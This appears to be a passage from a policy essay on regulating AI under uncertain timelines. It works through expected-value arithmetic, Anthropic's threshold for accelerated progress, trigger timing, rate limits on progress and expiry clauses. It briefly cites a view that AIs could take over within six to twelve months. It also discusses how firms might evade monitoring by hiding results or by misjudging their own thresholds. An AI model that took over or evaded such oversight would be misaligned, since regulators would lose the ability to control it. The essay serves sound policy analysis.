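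The row on credibility assumes that fast progress does not come this decade but has a 50 percent chance of coming in the next. It also assumes that a false alarm lowers the chance that governments act in time from 60 to 40 percent. Since action saves 20, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, on top of the original 1. Nobody has measured how much a false alarm about AI would reduce trust. It probably depends on what people gave up, because voters would remember a ban on useful products but hardly notice an unneeded inspection system. Forecasters can also limit the damage by warning about what would happen if AI reached a certain capability, instead of naming a year.

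Waiting can be better than acting now even when a measure passes the test. If the chance of fast progress is 40 percent, acting now on the measure that loses 10 in a slow world and saves 20 in a fast one is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. Suppose the government could instead wait a year, find out which world it was in, and act only if progress was fast. If acting late still saved 10, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.

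Waiting loses its advantage if a year's delay makes action much less effective. In a rapid takeoff, late action might save only 2, so waiting would be worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, less than acting now. But the government could also spend 1 now on monitoring equipment and draft legislation, so that acting a year later would still save 15. This option is worth 0.4 × 15 − 1 = 5, more than either acting now or simply waiting. This is a good reason to prepare a strict measure without yet imposing it, provided that the evidence does arrive within the year.

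### Triggers, and whether they would fire in time

Mowshowitz thinks a plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027, and must also have a fallback if they take longer. The deal in *AI 2040* would start too late for 2027 and perhaps too early for a danger in 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan suits a late arrival, but it offers no way to handle superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so a plan for the early case mostly has to find a way to gain time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, calls for a pause.

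A plan could satisfy both demands if it changed with the measured pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a trigger of this kind, a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold requires the company to observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

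The condition about causes helps prevent false alarms. AI progress sped up by about 90 percent around April 2024 and no explosion followed, so a trigger set slightly below a doubling would have fired without such a condition. But experts find the cause of an acceleration especially hard to establish, as in the dispute over Anthropic's experimental compute. The word "plausibly" means the company does not have to wait until the experts agree.

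In a securities filing at the start of November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. METR's best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an upper end of 2.8. The upper end would have met a trigger set at 2, but the best estimate would not. Whoever writes a trigger should therefore decide in advance how to treat uncertainty, or the company can choose the reading it prefers.

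The warning may have come too late. Progress sped up around October 2025, but outsiders confirmed it only 13 months later. At double the old pace, those 13 months brought about 26 months' worth of ordinary progress. By Cotra's naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within another year, but equipment for verifying an international deal is one to two years away. If the acceleration levels off instead, the warning may have come years before anyone needed it. Anthropic could have acted sooner, because its threshold also counts acceleration that the company expects. But a company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't.

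For a trigger to be early enough, it must satisfy a simple condition:

warning time ≥ time to confirm the signal + time to respond.

If officials need six months to confirm an acceleration and 18 months to install inspection equipment, the trigger has to come two years before the danger. No known signal reliably comes that early. Governments should therefore start the slow work, such as building equipment and training inspectors, without waiting for a trigger. They can wait for one before taking steps that need only weeks, such as sending inspectors into a company or limiting its use of new models.

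A response with greater downsides should also require stronger evidence. By the calculation above, a step with few downsides makes sense at a 5 percent chance of fast progress, and a harmful one only at 33 percent or more. An estimate whose upper end passes the threshold might therefore be enough to give officials access to a company's unpublished data, but limiting the company's research would need stronger evidence. Officials would learn more from the data before they had to decide whether to limit the research.

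### Limits that bind only when progress is fast

Some rules adapt without a trigger, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to keep models less than nine months old out of AI research. A direct speed limit would also bind harder the faster AI advanced. If p is now the pace of progress without the limit and M is the maximum pace allowed, the limit reduces progress by a share of

1 − M/p, when p is greater than M.

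Suppose regulators set M, the maximum rate of progress, at 1.5 times the earlier trend. The limit would not slow companies that advanced at the earlier pace. If progress became twice as fast, the limit would cut it by 25 percent, and if it became ten times as fast, by 85 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, the limit would require almost nothing of a company except measurement, which Narayanan and Kapoor should welcome as a way to reduce uncertainty. The limit would be difficult to apply because capability has no agreed unit, companies would have reason to hide their best results, and regulators would have to measure models that nobody outside the company uses.

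An expiry date is a cruder protection against a wrong forecast. If lawmakers adopt a limit in 2027 for three years at a time, they must renew it in 2030, 2033 and 2036 for it to apply in 2038. With a 70 percent chance of renewal each time, the limit has about a one-in-three chance of surviving until then (0.7³). Expiry would be welcome if the limit had proved useless, but dangerous if AI began to automate research in 2037. Lawmakers could let restrictions expire but keep the duty to report incidents and measure progress, so that a later government would at least know when it needed the restrictions again. They could also make renewal automatic if the measured pace was above a preset level.

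A plan also needs triggers for relaxing its rules. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI companies faced no slowdown and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. That would be a sensible date for a first review. Because missing an acceleration could do far more harm than keeping a rule that imposes little burden for too long, a government should require more evidence to relax its rules than to tighten them. It should also check why progress is slow. If companies are accumulating chips but still lack a necessary idea, one slow year is weak evidence that the next will also be slow.

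A limit on the pace of AI progress also makes progress look slow if it works. Suppose regulators hold companies to 1.5 times the earlier trend, see progress stay at that pace for two years and conclude that they can remove the limit. Progress might then jump to several times the allowed rate within months. Regulators would need to estimate how fast companies could go without the limit, for example by testing how much the newest models speed up researchers on a fixed set of tasks. If that speed-up kept growing while the published models improved slowly, the limit would be working, and removing it would be a mistake.
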